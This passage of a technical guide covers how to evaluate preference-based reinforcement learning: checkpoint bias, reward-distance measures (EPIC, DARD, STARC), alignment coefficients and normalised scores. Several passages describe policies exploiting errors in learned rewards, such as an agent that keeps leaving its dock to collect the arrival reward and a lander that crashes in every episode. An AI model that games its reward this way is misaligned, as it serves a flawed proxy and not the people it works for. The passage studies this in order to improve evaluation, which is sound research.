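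Picking the best checkpoint favours unstable methods because noisier scores are inflated more. If a method has a true score of 75 and a standard deviation of 4, the best of its 20 checkpoints would score about 82.5. For a method with a true score of 70 and a standard deviation of 12, the best would score about 92.4, making the worse method look much better. The same bias arises when a developer tries 50 settings once each and publishes the highest score. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this bias.

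SARA's procedure removes most of the luck, but it still uses the hidden reward to decide which part of training counts. The peak is sometimes real, because a policy may improve for a while and then get worse as it exploits errors in the learned reward. But a user without a reward function wouldn't know when to stop training to get the policy at the peak. For PbRL, the better main result is therefore the score at the last checkpoint, or the average over the last few, at a step fixed in advance. The full learning curve can show whether there was a peak.

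### Copied numbers and mismatched versions

Copying a competing method's score from its original paper saves computing time, but that score also depends on the paper's code, data version and scoring rule. Preference Transformer reported 84.5 on hopper-medium-replay with human labels. When Rajaram and colleagues retrained the method on the same labels, it scored 74.5, and SARA scored 84.7. SARA therefore leads the retrained version by about ten points, but would roughly tie with the published score. The retrained version did better with 10% of the labels reversed, scoring 86.3, which suggests that a few bad runs pulled down the 74.5. A paper in this position should report both the published and retrained scores and try to explain the gap.

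Yang and colleagues compared FB-PbRL with DPPO on human labels for the pen-turning robot hand. They ran FB-PbRL themselves but took DPPO's scores from its original paper. DPPO leads by six points on the first dataset, a gap that could come solely from different rules for choosing which checkpoint to report.

Version differences can be much larger. An and colleagues found a bug in how D4RL's ant mazes choose the goal. On the corrected mazes, leading offline algorithms scored below 12 even with the true reward, according to Rajaram and colleagues. Many published scores for these mazes are above 50 and can't be meaningfully compared with scores from the corrected version. Omi and colleagues warn about papers that copy results between older and newer releases of D4RL's environments.

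When CQL came last in Omi and colleagues' continuous-control comparison, they ran its developers' code on the same data and got similar results, so a simple coding error is unlikely. This check is worth making whenever a well-known method does surprisingly badly.

### What a paper should report

- **Labels:** the number of questions asked, answers used, distinct segments and derived training pairs, and how many updates the reward network received.
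- **Questions:** who or what chose the pairs, and how the same learner does with random pairs. For online methods, also the training steps at which labels arrived.
- **Tuning:** the settings tried, the number of trials for each method including the rivals, and the score that decided between them. If that score was the hidden reward, the paper should state it plainly.
- **Runs:** the number of seeds, which parts of the method each seed repeats, and what the ± sign measures.
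- **Checkpoints:** the rule for choosing one, fixed before the runs, and the number of test episodes. If the main result is a maximum, the last checkpoint's score belongs next to it.
- **Versions:** the exact dataset, environment and reward function, with a mark on every number copied from another paper.
- **Tasks:** results for each task, including any that the developers tried and left out.

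## Judging the learned reward directly, and behaviour that has no score

A policy's return reflects both the learned reward and the algorithm that trained on it, so a low return doesn't show which of them failed. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a high return can mislead too. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. As long as the agent can reach A, nobody will notice the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent will choose C, the outcome the user likes least.

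*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar case in a small grid world. The learned reward closely matched the true reward in the original environment. Adding a second goal block distorted the learned reward's values, though it still produced a good policy. But with an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, giving a true return of 0.

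### Training a new policy from scratch

The simplest extra test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) observe that evaluators mostly score the policy trained alongside the reward. They find that rewards learned from preferences can fail to train a new policy, and that the severity of the failure depends on the reward model's design and the data.

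In Gleave and colleagues' maze task, an agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19. Two versions of AIRL, which infers a reward from demonstrations and trains a policy alongside it, produced policies with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. New policies trained on the finished rewards had returns of only −27.3 and −30.7. The original policies had probably stayed where the reward was accurate, while the new ones had to start elsewhere. A new policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons did much better, with a return of −5.57.

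The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* retrained policies with new seeds and got close to the best possible performance on simulated traffic, glucose-monitoring and pandemic tasks. But on the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than were used while learning the reward.

Most offline methods with a separate reward network finish training that network before they train the policy, so their ordinary score already includes this test. Online methods need an additional run.

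### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

An evaluator can also test the learned reward without a policy, by setting aside some labelled pairs and training the reward network on the others. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the network gives the preferred segment the higher total reward. If 20% of the held-out labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward will have an accuracy of only about 80%, so accuracy needs to be read alongside how often the labellers agree with each other.

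The held-out pairs should not share segments with the training pairs. Each segment in one of LiRE's ranked lists appears in many pairs, so a random split of the pairs would put nearly every segment in both sets. Holding out whole lists avoids this.

Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. *Position* (2026) compares three reward models for robots with human rankings of recorded attempts. Accuracy was in the low to mid-60s per cent for pouring and reorienting objects, and between 52% and 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. An average over tasks therefore depends on how many pairs come from each task.

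*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) reports a more serious failure of the same kind. A language model judged written descriptions of a simulated lunar lander, which had to land on the left half of its pad. Before training, the judge chose the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. In all five training runs, the lander then crashed in every episode. The test had left out pairs of two crashes, which make up almost all pairs early in training, and the descriptions didn't mention speed or leg contact. Adding these details raised accuracy from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes, but accuracy stayed at 53% on crashes with nearly equal returns.

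This judge supplied labels, but a learned reward can fail the same way, so it also needs testing on pairs from both early and late in training. The late pairs matter because the final policy is most likely to exploit errors in the reward.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Yu trained reward networks on simulated comparisons and then ran PPO on the learned rewards, with ten runs per task. The learned reward for HalfCheetah explained 99% of the comparisons, but its policies averaged 2,371, against 4,488 with the true reward. The learned reward for Hopper explained nearly all the comparisons, and its policies did about as well as those trained with the true reward (1,827 against 1,761).

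In another experiment, Yu guided the policy using only a learned estimate of each action's value. The policy improved for about 1.2 million steps and then got steadily worse, while the estimate's accuracy stayed at about 67%. That accuracy came from comparing states, but the policy was exploiting errors in how the estimate ranked actions.

Policy scores sometimes can't distinguish between learned rewards. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), rewards were learned with different rules for choosing questions, and the policies trained on them all performed similarly, as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Any advantage of one rule must therefore be found by testing the reward directly, but a control that trains policies on a wrong reward should come first.

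### Correlation with the task reward

When the task reward is available, the evaluator can plot it against the learned reward. Choi and colleagues did this for Meta-World's Box Close task, with one point per 25-step segment. Training on ranked lists gave a clearly higher correlation than training on independent pairs. In the plots, high rewards are also further apart with LiRE's linear formula than with the exponential one.

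| Success rate on Box Close (%) | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10.3 | 22.7 |
| Linear | 11.3 | 51.5 |

The linear function made almost no difference by itself, perhaps because spreading out the best segments only helps if the network has identified them correctly. The plots cover the segments used for training, so they can't show how well the rewards work on new ones.

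Choi and colleagues report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It falls if the learned reward stretches the top of the range, even when every segment keeps its rank. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, depends only on order, so reporting both shows whether the network got the order wrong or only the spacing.

The difference matters for Yang and colleagues' plots of the walker's running and flipping tasks, where the learned rewards bunch towards the middle of the range. Bunching would be harmless if it shrank all differences equally, but here it was harmful. When Yang and colleagues used the learned reward instead of the true one to identify the task for the same pre-trained agent, the agent's return was much lower.

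### Distances that ignore harmless changes

A learned reward can correlate poorly with the task reward and still lead to the same decisions. One reason is *potential-based shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a height $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains reward on the way up and pays it back on the way down. (The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.)

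EPIC, a distance between rewards proposed by Gleave and colleagues, removes the effects of shaping and scale before comparing two rewards. For example, a robot is either in a corridor or at its charging dock, and at each step it can stay or switch. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends at the dock. The shaped reward adds a shaping term to the true reward, with a potential of 10 at the dock and $\gamma=0.9$. A faulty reward gives 1 for arriving at the dock but nothing for staying there.

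| Move | True | Shaped | Faulty | True, standardised | Shaped, standardised | Faulty, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Corridor to dock | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Dock to corridor | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

If both states are equally likely and the reward depends only on the move, the calculation is:

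1. Average the reward over all moves out of each state. For the shaped reward, this gives $m=5$ for the corridor and $m=-5$ for the dock, with an overall average of $\bar m=0$.
2. Standardise each reward with $C(s,s')=R(s,s')+\gamma m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\bar m$. For the shaped reward's move from corridor to dock, this is $10-4.5-5-0=0.5$.
3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

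The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true one, and the faulty reward is at 0.67. Without step 2, the distances would be 0.38 and 0.46, and the two would look about equally wrong. An agent trained on the faulty reward would keep leaving the dock so that it could arrive again.

In Gleave and colleagues' maze, EPIC ranked the rewards roughly correctly. On transitions from random behaviour, the reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, while the two AIRL rewards that failed to train new policies had distances of 0.57 and 0.78.

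The result still depends on which transitions the evaluator samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on random transitions. On an expert's transitions it was practically 0. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, among the worst results. The problem was visible on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, where the distance was 0.397.

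They also prove that a small enough distance guarantees a small loss of return, but the guarantee is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the loss is at least 1,600 times the distance times the reward's typical size. At a distance of 0.1, the bound is therefore at least 160 times the typical reward, while collecting that reward at every step gives a discounted return of only 100 times its size.

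EPIC has a weakness with learned rewards because step 1 averages over moves to every state, including physically impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that such moves don't appear in the network's training data, so its outputs for them may be meaningless. The distance proposed in that paper, DARD, uses only next states that the agent can reach. The distances in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also ignore how a reward is divided among the chance outcomes of an action, since only the average affects the expected return. They are 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

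Skalse and colleagues tested how well each distance correlated with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. Measuring the size of the rewards differently reduced the correlation for EPIC's method to 0.052.

In a continuous robot-arm task, the STARC estimates were much less precise. The estimated distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, and the distance to its exact opposite was 1.71 instead of 2. The four rewards tested were still in the right order, so such estimates can rank rewards, but a distance of 0.90 doesn't show that a reward is bad.

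STARC distances suit methods that learn from regret-based labels. If a network learned the advantage of every action perfectly, its outputs might still correlate poorly with the task reward, because the advantage includes the value of what comes later. Its STARC distance from the task reward would be 0, since the advantage ranks policies in the same order as the task reward.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

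All these distances require the task reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that needs only a person's preferences, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. With $P$ pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ on which they disagree, it is

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}},$$

where $X$ counts pairs tied only under the reward and $Y$ pairs tied only for the person. It runs from −1 to 1.

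Their example is a self-driving car whose reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving with a 10% risk of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would probably rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 0.67 corresponds to an accuracy of 83%. Like accuracy, it depends on which pairs are chosen, but it treats ties consistently. Shaping doesn't affect the coefficient in tasks without a time limit if the compared behaviours start from the same states, but it can change the order of short segments that end in different states.

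Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of hand-written rewards for a grid world with food and water. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. This is good evidence that the coefficient can predict policy performance, but the conditions were favourable because the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own score, and a real expert would make mistakes.

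The number of comparisons needed for a reliable coefficient probably varies by task. In the grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with coefficients from 1,200. In a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found the coefficient reliable only above a certain number of preferences. The full set had 400 preferences, whereas the main experiments had collected at most 40.

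*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the coefficient directly on pairwise human labels, so a PbRL evaluator can compute it from an ordinary held-out set of those labels. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with the task reward. Its method, R4, scored 0.72 on the walker, compared with 0.47 for PEBBLE, but 0.60 on the cheetah, compared with PEBBLE's 0.88. The trajectories came from training, and if each method was scored only on its own, a shared set would make the comparison fairer.

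### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Accuracy, rank correlation and the alignment coefficient all ignore how far apart the learned reward places two behaviours. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why this distance matters for language models, which also learn from rewards fitted to preferences. If the learned reward has low variance over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce, the policy gets hardly any signal about which way to change. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower bound that grows as this variance falls, in proportion to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$.

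Suppose a model gives one of two answers, each half the time. An accurate reward scores them 0.50 and 0.51, a variance of 0.000025. Another reward scores them 0.25 and 0.75, a variance of 0.0625. The variance is 2,500 times larger, so with everything else equal the lower bound on training time is about one-fourteenth as long. The second reward may be better for training even if it misranks many answers that the model rarely gives.

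In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a learned reward sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did, because its scores for different outputs were further apart. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward for one initial policy may be a poor one for another. A reward model's score is therefore incomplete if it doesn't account for the policy being trained.

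The proof covers policy-gradient methods, but much of offline PbRL uses other algorithms, such as IQL. These seem likely to have a similar problem, because learned rewards that barely differ would bring them close to behaviour cloning, much as zero rewards do. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the spread of learned returns over the current policy's segments with the spread over the whole dataset.

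### Behaviour with no written reward

A behaviour such as a backflip has no task reward, so researchers can't correlate the learned reward with it or report a return. If the behaviour has a clear definition, a program can count how often it occurs. For their pole on a cart, Shin and colleagues counted a step as balanced if the pole was within 24 degrees of upright and the cart was in view. The random recordings averaged 23 balanced steps out of 200, and the policy trained from preferences averaged 111.

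The average doesn't show whether the policy balances the pole for about half of every episode or for nearly all of some episodes. There is also no upper reference. Training an agent with a programmed count of balanced steps as its reward would show how many are achievable.

A count can also leave out part of the goal. In the spinning tasks, the preferred behaviour was to spin as fast as possible, but the count includes any step with the pole turning in the right direction, however slowly. The clockwise policy had about 62 fewer counted steps per episode than the anticlockwise one, although the tasks are mirror images. That gap is too large to be explained by the reported standard errors, 0.14 and 1.43, but might come from differences between training runs.

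Several counts are more informative than one. In Yu's lunar-lander experiment with the improved descriptions, 99% of the episodes that didn't crash ended on the left side, as intended. But only 27% of all episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when an oracle gave the labels.

Other behaviours are harder to count. Shin and colleagues trained policies that make a ball trace the shape of a 2 or a Z and avoid a forbidden region on its way to a goal, and they show the results as pictures. The share of episodes that enter the forbidden region would be easy to report too. Human judgement is more practical for the shapes and for qualities such as a natural gait.

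Pictures and videos show what a policy does, but they give little evidence of how often it does it. A policy that succeeds in 20% of episodes has an 89% chance of producing at least one success in ten attempts, and the video may show that one. A researcher can also choose the best training run. Fixing the checkpoint in advance and publishing, say, the first ten episodes from every run removes most of this freedom.

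To compare two methods, people can watch their final policies side by side:

1. Record episodes from several training runs of each method, with the same starting positions for both.
2. Recruit people who gave no training labels, and hide which method produced which clip.
3. Show whole episodes where possible, with left and right in random order, and allow ties.
4. Ask which clip better achieves the stated goal, and separately whether each clip achieves it at all. Otherwise, a method can win by failing less badly.
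5. Report the results for each training run, since 50 opinions on one run say little about the method.

With 50 independent judgements and no ties, one policy must win at least 33 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparisons are probably more reliable than marks out of ten. When Yu had two language models judge lander descriptions, they ordered 64% to 66% of pairs correctly by ranking or direct comparison, but only 55% to 57% by scoring each description. Scoring did worse partly because about half of the scores tied. People may use a scale better than these models did.

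The choice of measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the learned reward predict new preferences? | Held-out accuracy or the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Labels on segments not used in training |
| Does it give similar values to the task reward? | Pearson and rank correlation | The task reward and new segments |
| Would it lead to the same decisions? | EPIC, DARD or STARC | The task reward and widely varied transitions |
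| Does it separate what the policy does now? | Spread of learned returns | Recent segments from the policy |
| Can it train another policy? | Retraining from scratch | A new run and a way to score it |
| How often does the desired behaviour occur? | A count per episode | A clear definition and randomly chosen episodes |
| Which policy do people prefer? | Blind side-by-side judgement | New judges and several training runs |

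## Turning returns into normalised scores

Most PbRL papers report the return on the hidden task reward, but the size of a return depends on the task. With the true reward, Shin and colleagues' offline agents collected 4,096.0 on halfcheetah-medium, 134.6 in the medium maze and 0.3 in a kitchen task. A 4% improvement on halfcheetah-medium adds more points than the agent's entire return in the maze. Researchers therefore rescale returns against reference policies, and the choice of references can greatly change the score. One policy discussed below scores 176.4 on one scale and 10.7 on another.

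A shared reward range doesn't make returns comparable across tasks. Returns on the Control Suite's walker always lie between 0 and 1,000, but Metcalf and colleagues point out that standing, walking and running still can't be compared directly, because standing is easy for their learning algorithm and running is hard.

### Dividing by the return of a true-reward agent

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues divide the method's average return by that of an agent trained on the task reward:

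$$\text{score}=\frac{J_{\text{method}}}{J_{\text{true}}}.$$

A score of 1, or 100%, means that an agent trained on preference labels earned the same return as one trained on the reward itself. A score of 0 means a return of zero, which is not necessarily what an untrained agent gets.

B-Pref's main results use this ratio at the end of training. Metcalf and colleagues calculate it at every point in training and average the results:

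$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{J_{\text{method}}(t)}{J_{\text{true}}(t)}.$$

This version rewards fast learning, which is useful when the aim is to save labels or training time. But it can't be converted into a final return, and it becomes unstable when the true-reward agent has hardly started to learn. Here is an invented example with five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
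|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-reward agent | 10 | 300 | 700 | 900 | 950 |
| Method | 30 | 150 | 350 | 630 | 855 |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The average ratio is 1.12, although the method trailed the other agent at every checkpoint except the first, where both performed very poorly. The final ratio is 0.90. Dividing the method's total over all checkpoints by the other agent's total gives 0.70, which still measures learning speed but gives the first checkpoint very little weight.

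### Subtracting what a random agent gets

Suppose a random agent has a return of 200, a method 400 and a true-reward agent 900. B-Pref's ratio is 400/900 = 0.44. The random agent would score 0.22 on the same scale, so half of the method's score requires no learning. Subtracting the random return from both numbers gives

$$\frac{J_{\text{method}}-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{random}}}=\frac{400-200}{900-200}=0.29.$$

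The method has covered 29% of the distance between random behaviour and the true-reward agent.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the second formula's score unchanged, as long as all episodes have the same length. If the designer adds 1 per step to episodes of 1,000 steps, the ratio rises from 0.44 to 1,400/1,900 = 0.74, while the second formula's score stays at 0.29.

When returns are negative, the plain ratio gives worse agents higher scores. On a traffic task in D4RL, Shin and colleagues report a return of −42.5 with the true reward and −166.2 for a random policy. The random policy's ratio would be 3.9, compared with 1.0 for the better agent.

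The ratio is reasonable for tasks like the walker, where rewards are never negative and an agent that can't stand earns little. It also needs only one reference.

### Which policy counts as 100

D4RL, OPRL and JumpStart all subtract a random policy's return, but they use different policies as the upper reference:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{J_{\text{method}}-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{reference}}-J_{\text{random}}}.$$

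| Scale | What 0 means | What 100 means |
|---|---|---|
| B-Pref | A return of zero | The return of an agent trained on the task reward |
| Metcalf and colleagues | A return of zero throughout training | The same return as the true-reward agent, on average over training |
| D4RL | A fixed random return for the environment | A fixed expert return for the environment |
| OPRL | The return of a random policy | The return of the same offline algorithm with the true reward |
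| JumpStart | The average return of 100 random episodes | The average return of the recorded episodes |

(B-Pref and JumpStart print 1 instead of 100.)

D4RL's references are the same for everyone, so readers can directly compare scores from two papers that use the same version of an environment. But the expert level is a convention and doesn't match the average score of the expert recordings, which is 108.5 for the hopper and 88.1 for the halfcheetah. A score of 95 is therefore below the recorded average for the hopper and above it for the halfcheetah.

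OPRL's upper reference is specific to the dataset and the algorithm, so it can be used to measure how much an agent loses when the learned reward replaces the true one, which matters most for a new way of learning rewards. A low D4RL score can't isolate this loss, because the low score may come from the offline algorithm or the data.

In JumpStart, Omi and colleagues treat whatever policy recorded the data as the expert and estimate its return from the dataset itself. They can then handle all their datasets the same way, even though Minari, their source, provides fixed references only for the datasets it took over from D4RL (31 of 338, according to *Minari* (2026)). This scale is suited to testing whether an offline method improves on its data.

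A JumpStart score depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. A halfcheetah policy that scores 50 on D4RL's scale would get a JumpStart score of about 123 on the medium dataset, where recordings average 40.7, and about 57 on the expert dataset. The halfcheetah-random recordings average −0.1, so the two references nearly coincide and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

### A score of 176.4

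The highest score among Shin and colleagues' main results is 176.4, on halfcheetah-expert. It belongs to the version of OPRL that asks about pairs on which its reward networks disagree. The true-reward agent's return on this dataset was only 467.8, and the random policy's was −285.8. The score therefore corresponds to a return of

$$-285.8+1.764\times(467.8+285.8)\approx 1{,}044.$$

D4RL's references for the halfcheetah are −280.18 and 12,135. On that scale the same policy scores

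$$100\times\frac{1{,}044+280.18}{12{,}135+280.18}\approx 10.7.$$

The conversion gives a very different picture of all five halfcheetah datasets:

| Dataset | True-reward return | OPRL's score | Implied return | Score on D4RL's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-expert | 467.8 | 176.4 | 1,044 | 10.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | 113.7 | 52 | 2.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 103.0 | 4,227 | 36.3 |
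| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 100.0 | 4,138 | 35.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 669.9 | 91.0 | 584 | 7.0 |

These conversions assume that OPRL's scores were computed using the same true-reward returns as the wrong-reward experiment. The kitchen results are consistent with this. On kitchen-mixed, all five published scores match two-decimal returns divided by 0.30, and on kitchen-partial they fit division by 0.34. Both divisors round to the 0.3 in the wrong-reward experiment. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't prove that the halfcheetah scores use the same runs.

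If they do, the 176.4 mostly reflects a weak reference. The true-reward agent scores 6.0 on D4RL's scale, while the recordings it learned from average 88.1, so the offline algorithm failed even to copy its data. Training on a constant reward gives 105.7 on OPRL's scale, so an agent can score above 100 on this dataset without any labels.

On halfcheetah-medium, OPRL's scale works as intended. The score of 103.0 on that scale shows that the agent did no worse with the learned reward than with the true reward, which can't be seen from its low D4RL score of 36.3.

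A weak reference can also distort comparisons between online methods. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) compares PEBBLE and PrefPPO on the walker. With 50 oracle labels, PrefPPO scored 0.51 and PEBBLE 0.21. With 1,000 labels, they scored 1.0 and 0.85. Yet the paper describes PrefPPO's performance as poor and drops it from the experiments with images. This is probably because each method's score is relative to its own learning algorithm's return. PrefPPO uses PPO, which learns more slowly than the SAC algorithm used by PEBBLE, so its reference is easier to match. To compare methods built on different algorithms, an evaluator should divide all their returns by the same reference.

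### When the references are close together

Dividing by a small gap between the true-reward and random returns magnifies noise. In the kitchen task, the true-reward return was about 0.3 and the random return was 0, so a difference of 0.01 in return changes the normalised score by about 3 points.

Suppose a kitchen agent earns a return of 1 in 30% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and the experimenter tests three runs for 100 episodes each. The average return then has a standard error of 0.026, or about 9 points on OPRL's scale. The true-reward agent's return has a similar error, so two equally good agents would typically differ by about 12 points. Variation between training runs adds to this difference.

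Shin and colleagues report scores on kitchen-complete from 48.5 to 158.8, depending on how OPRL chooses its questions. They conclude that two of the rules for choosing questions, with scores of 105.0 and 158.8, led to better performance than the true reward. The score of 105.0 is no evidence for this, since it corresponds to a difference in return of about 0.015. The score of 158.8 is more interesting, but confirming it would take more than three runs.

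Errors in the reference affect all methods on a task in the same way. If the true-reward return is 20% too low and the random return is 0, every score on that task is 25% too high. The order of the methods stays the same, but their distances from 100 and from each other change.

Using the best wrong reward instead of the random policy as the lower reference would show more directly what the labels contributed, but the gap between the lower and upper references would often be too small. On halfcheetah-medium, only 111.6 points separate the true reward from a constant one, and OPRL's score of 103.0 would become 218. On a dataset like this, raw returns are more informative than any normalised score.

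### Scores above 100 and below 0

A score above 100 means something different on each scale. On D4RL's scale, the policy beat a fixed expert level. On JumpStart's, it beat the average recording, which may be an easy target. On OPRL's and B-Pref's, it beat an agent that had access to the true reward, and there are several possible reasons:

- The true-reward runs were unlucky, or too few.
- The algorithm couldn't make good use of the true reward, as on halfcheetah-expert.
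- The learned reward was easier to learn from.

The quadruped results in the dynamics-aware rewards paper probably belong to the last group. Its method, REED, scored 1.10 with 500 labels and 1.3 with 2,000. The researchers also froze some of the learned rewards and trained new agents on them. To their surprise, these agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward when the learned reward came from more than 200 labels. Training on a learned reward can therefore work better than training on the true one, and capping scores at 100 would hide this.

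Zero isn't a floor either. In the medium maze, the agent trained on a constant reward scores −16 on OPRL's scale.

### Success rates beside normalised returns

B-Pref uses the ratio for its two walking tasks and success rates for its two robot-arm tasks. Both usually lie between 0 and 1, but they measure different things. A success rate of 60% means that the arm failed in two out of five episodes, whereas a walker that never falls but walks slowly may get a normalised return of 60%.

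Equal success rates can also give different normalised scores. In Choi and colleagues' Meta-World results, LiRE succeeds 79.1% of the time on both Dial Turn and Button Press Topdown Wall. Dividing by the true-reward agent's success rates, 75.4% and 56.3%, gives LiRE normalised scores of 105 and 140 respectively.

A success rate already has a clear meaning, so there is little reason to rescale it. Printing the true-reward agent's success rate next to it is better, because this shows readers how hard the task was for the algorithm.

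### A headline of 83% and 66%

The abstract of the REED paper illustrates several of these difficulties. REED also trains the reward network to predict the next state from the current state and action, so that the network can learn from all of the agent's experience as well as from labelled pairs. The distillation version trains the network to bring its prediction closer to the state that actually followed, while the contrastive version trains it to tell that state apart from other states.

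The abstract names three Control Suite tasks: quadruped-walk, walker-walk and cheetah-run. It reports that, with 50 labels, REED recovers 83% of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward in quadruped-walk and 66% in walker-walk, compared with 38% and 21% for PEBBLE. It gives no figure for cheetah-run, where the two versions of REED scored 0.63 and 0.70 and PEBBLE scored 0.35.

The 83% and the 66% belong to different versions of the method:

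| Score with 50 oracle labels | Quadruped-walk | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Distillation REED | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Contrastive REED | 0.83 or 0.31 | 0.62 |

The paper reports two different quadruped scores for contrastive REED. The detailed results give 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The main results give 0.31 and list the 0.83, with the same standard deviation, under a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net. The discussion supports the higher figure for REED, so the two entries in the main results are probably swapped. Taken alone, the main results show Meta-Reward-Net winning and contrastive REED doing worse than PEBBLE.

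The percentages are also averages over all of training, so a policy that scores 83% may have ended well above or below 83% of the true-reward agent's return. The paper credits B-Pref with the measure, but B-Pref's formula does not average over training, so scores from the two papers are not comparable, even for PEBBLE on the same task.

The measure doesn't subtract the return of a random policy, which may matter on the quadruped. When PEBBLE learned from images, it scored 0.28 with 50 labels and 0.23 with 100, 250 or 500. An agent may therefore get almost a quarter of the true-reward return without learning anything from the labels. If the same holds for body-state inputs, subtracting 0.23 from both the agent's score and the true-reward score would change REED's 83% to roughly 78% and PEBBLE's 38% to roughly 19%. REED's advantage would then be larger than the headline scores suggest.

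The abstract also claims that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500. Compared with PEBBLE, this holds on the quadruped (0.83 against 0.56), if the higher figure is right. REED's better version with 50 labels scored lower than PEBBLE with 500 on the walker (0.66 against 0.74) and the cheetah (0.70 against 0.86). With ten runs and standard deviations of up to 0.28, these two shortfalls could be due to chance, but the results don't show that the methods perform equally well.

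REED clearly helps when labels are scarce, since both versions of it scored far above PEBBLE on the walker and cheetah tasks. If the detailed results are correct, an accurate headline would have been that contrastive REED averaged 62% to 83% of the true-reward agent's return over the course of training on three tasks, while PEBBLE averaged 21% to 38%.

### Choosing a scale and reporting it

The right scale depends on the claim:

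- **The learned reward is nearly as good as the true one.** Subtract the random return and use the same algorithm, data and training time with the true reward as 100. First check on a fixed scale, or against the average recording, that this reference is any good.
- **The method compares well with published offline results.** Use D4RL's fixed references, and only for the environment versions they belong to.
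- **The method improves on its data.** Use the average recorded return as 100, unless the data are close to random.
- **The method learns faster.** Divide total returns over training, and give the final score as well.
- **The robot completes the task.** Give the success rate without rescaling it.

It helps to compare the gap between the references with the standard error of the upper one before normalising. If the gap is ten times the standard error, an error of one standard error in the upper reference moves a score of 100 by about 10 points. If the gap is only three or four times the standard error, raw returns are the better choice.

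The paper should print the raw returns of the method and both references, whatever the scale, so that readers can calculate any other score. For the earlier example, a complete entry would be "Return 400, score 29 (0 = random policy, 200; 100 = SAC with the task reward after 500,000 steps, 900; ten runs each)."

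## Averaging scores across tasks, and how the average can mislead

Once scores share a scale, researchers can average them across tasks. A method tested on eight tasks with six runs each has 48 scores, but an abstract usually reports only one number. How researchers combine the scores can determine which method ranks first. In the example below, four reasonable summaries of the same results rank three preference methods in four different orders.

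### The common summaries

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, define the summaries that most evaluators now use. Here is an invented method with three runs on each of four tasks, on a scale where 1 is the target:

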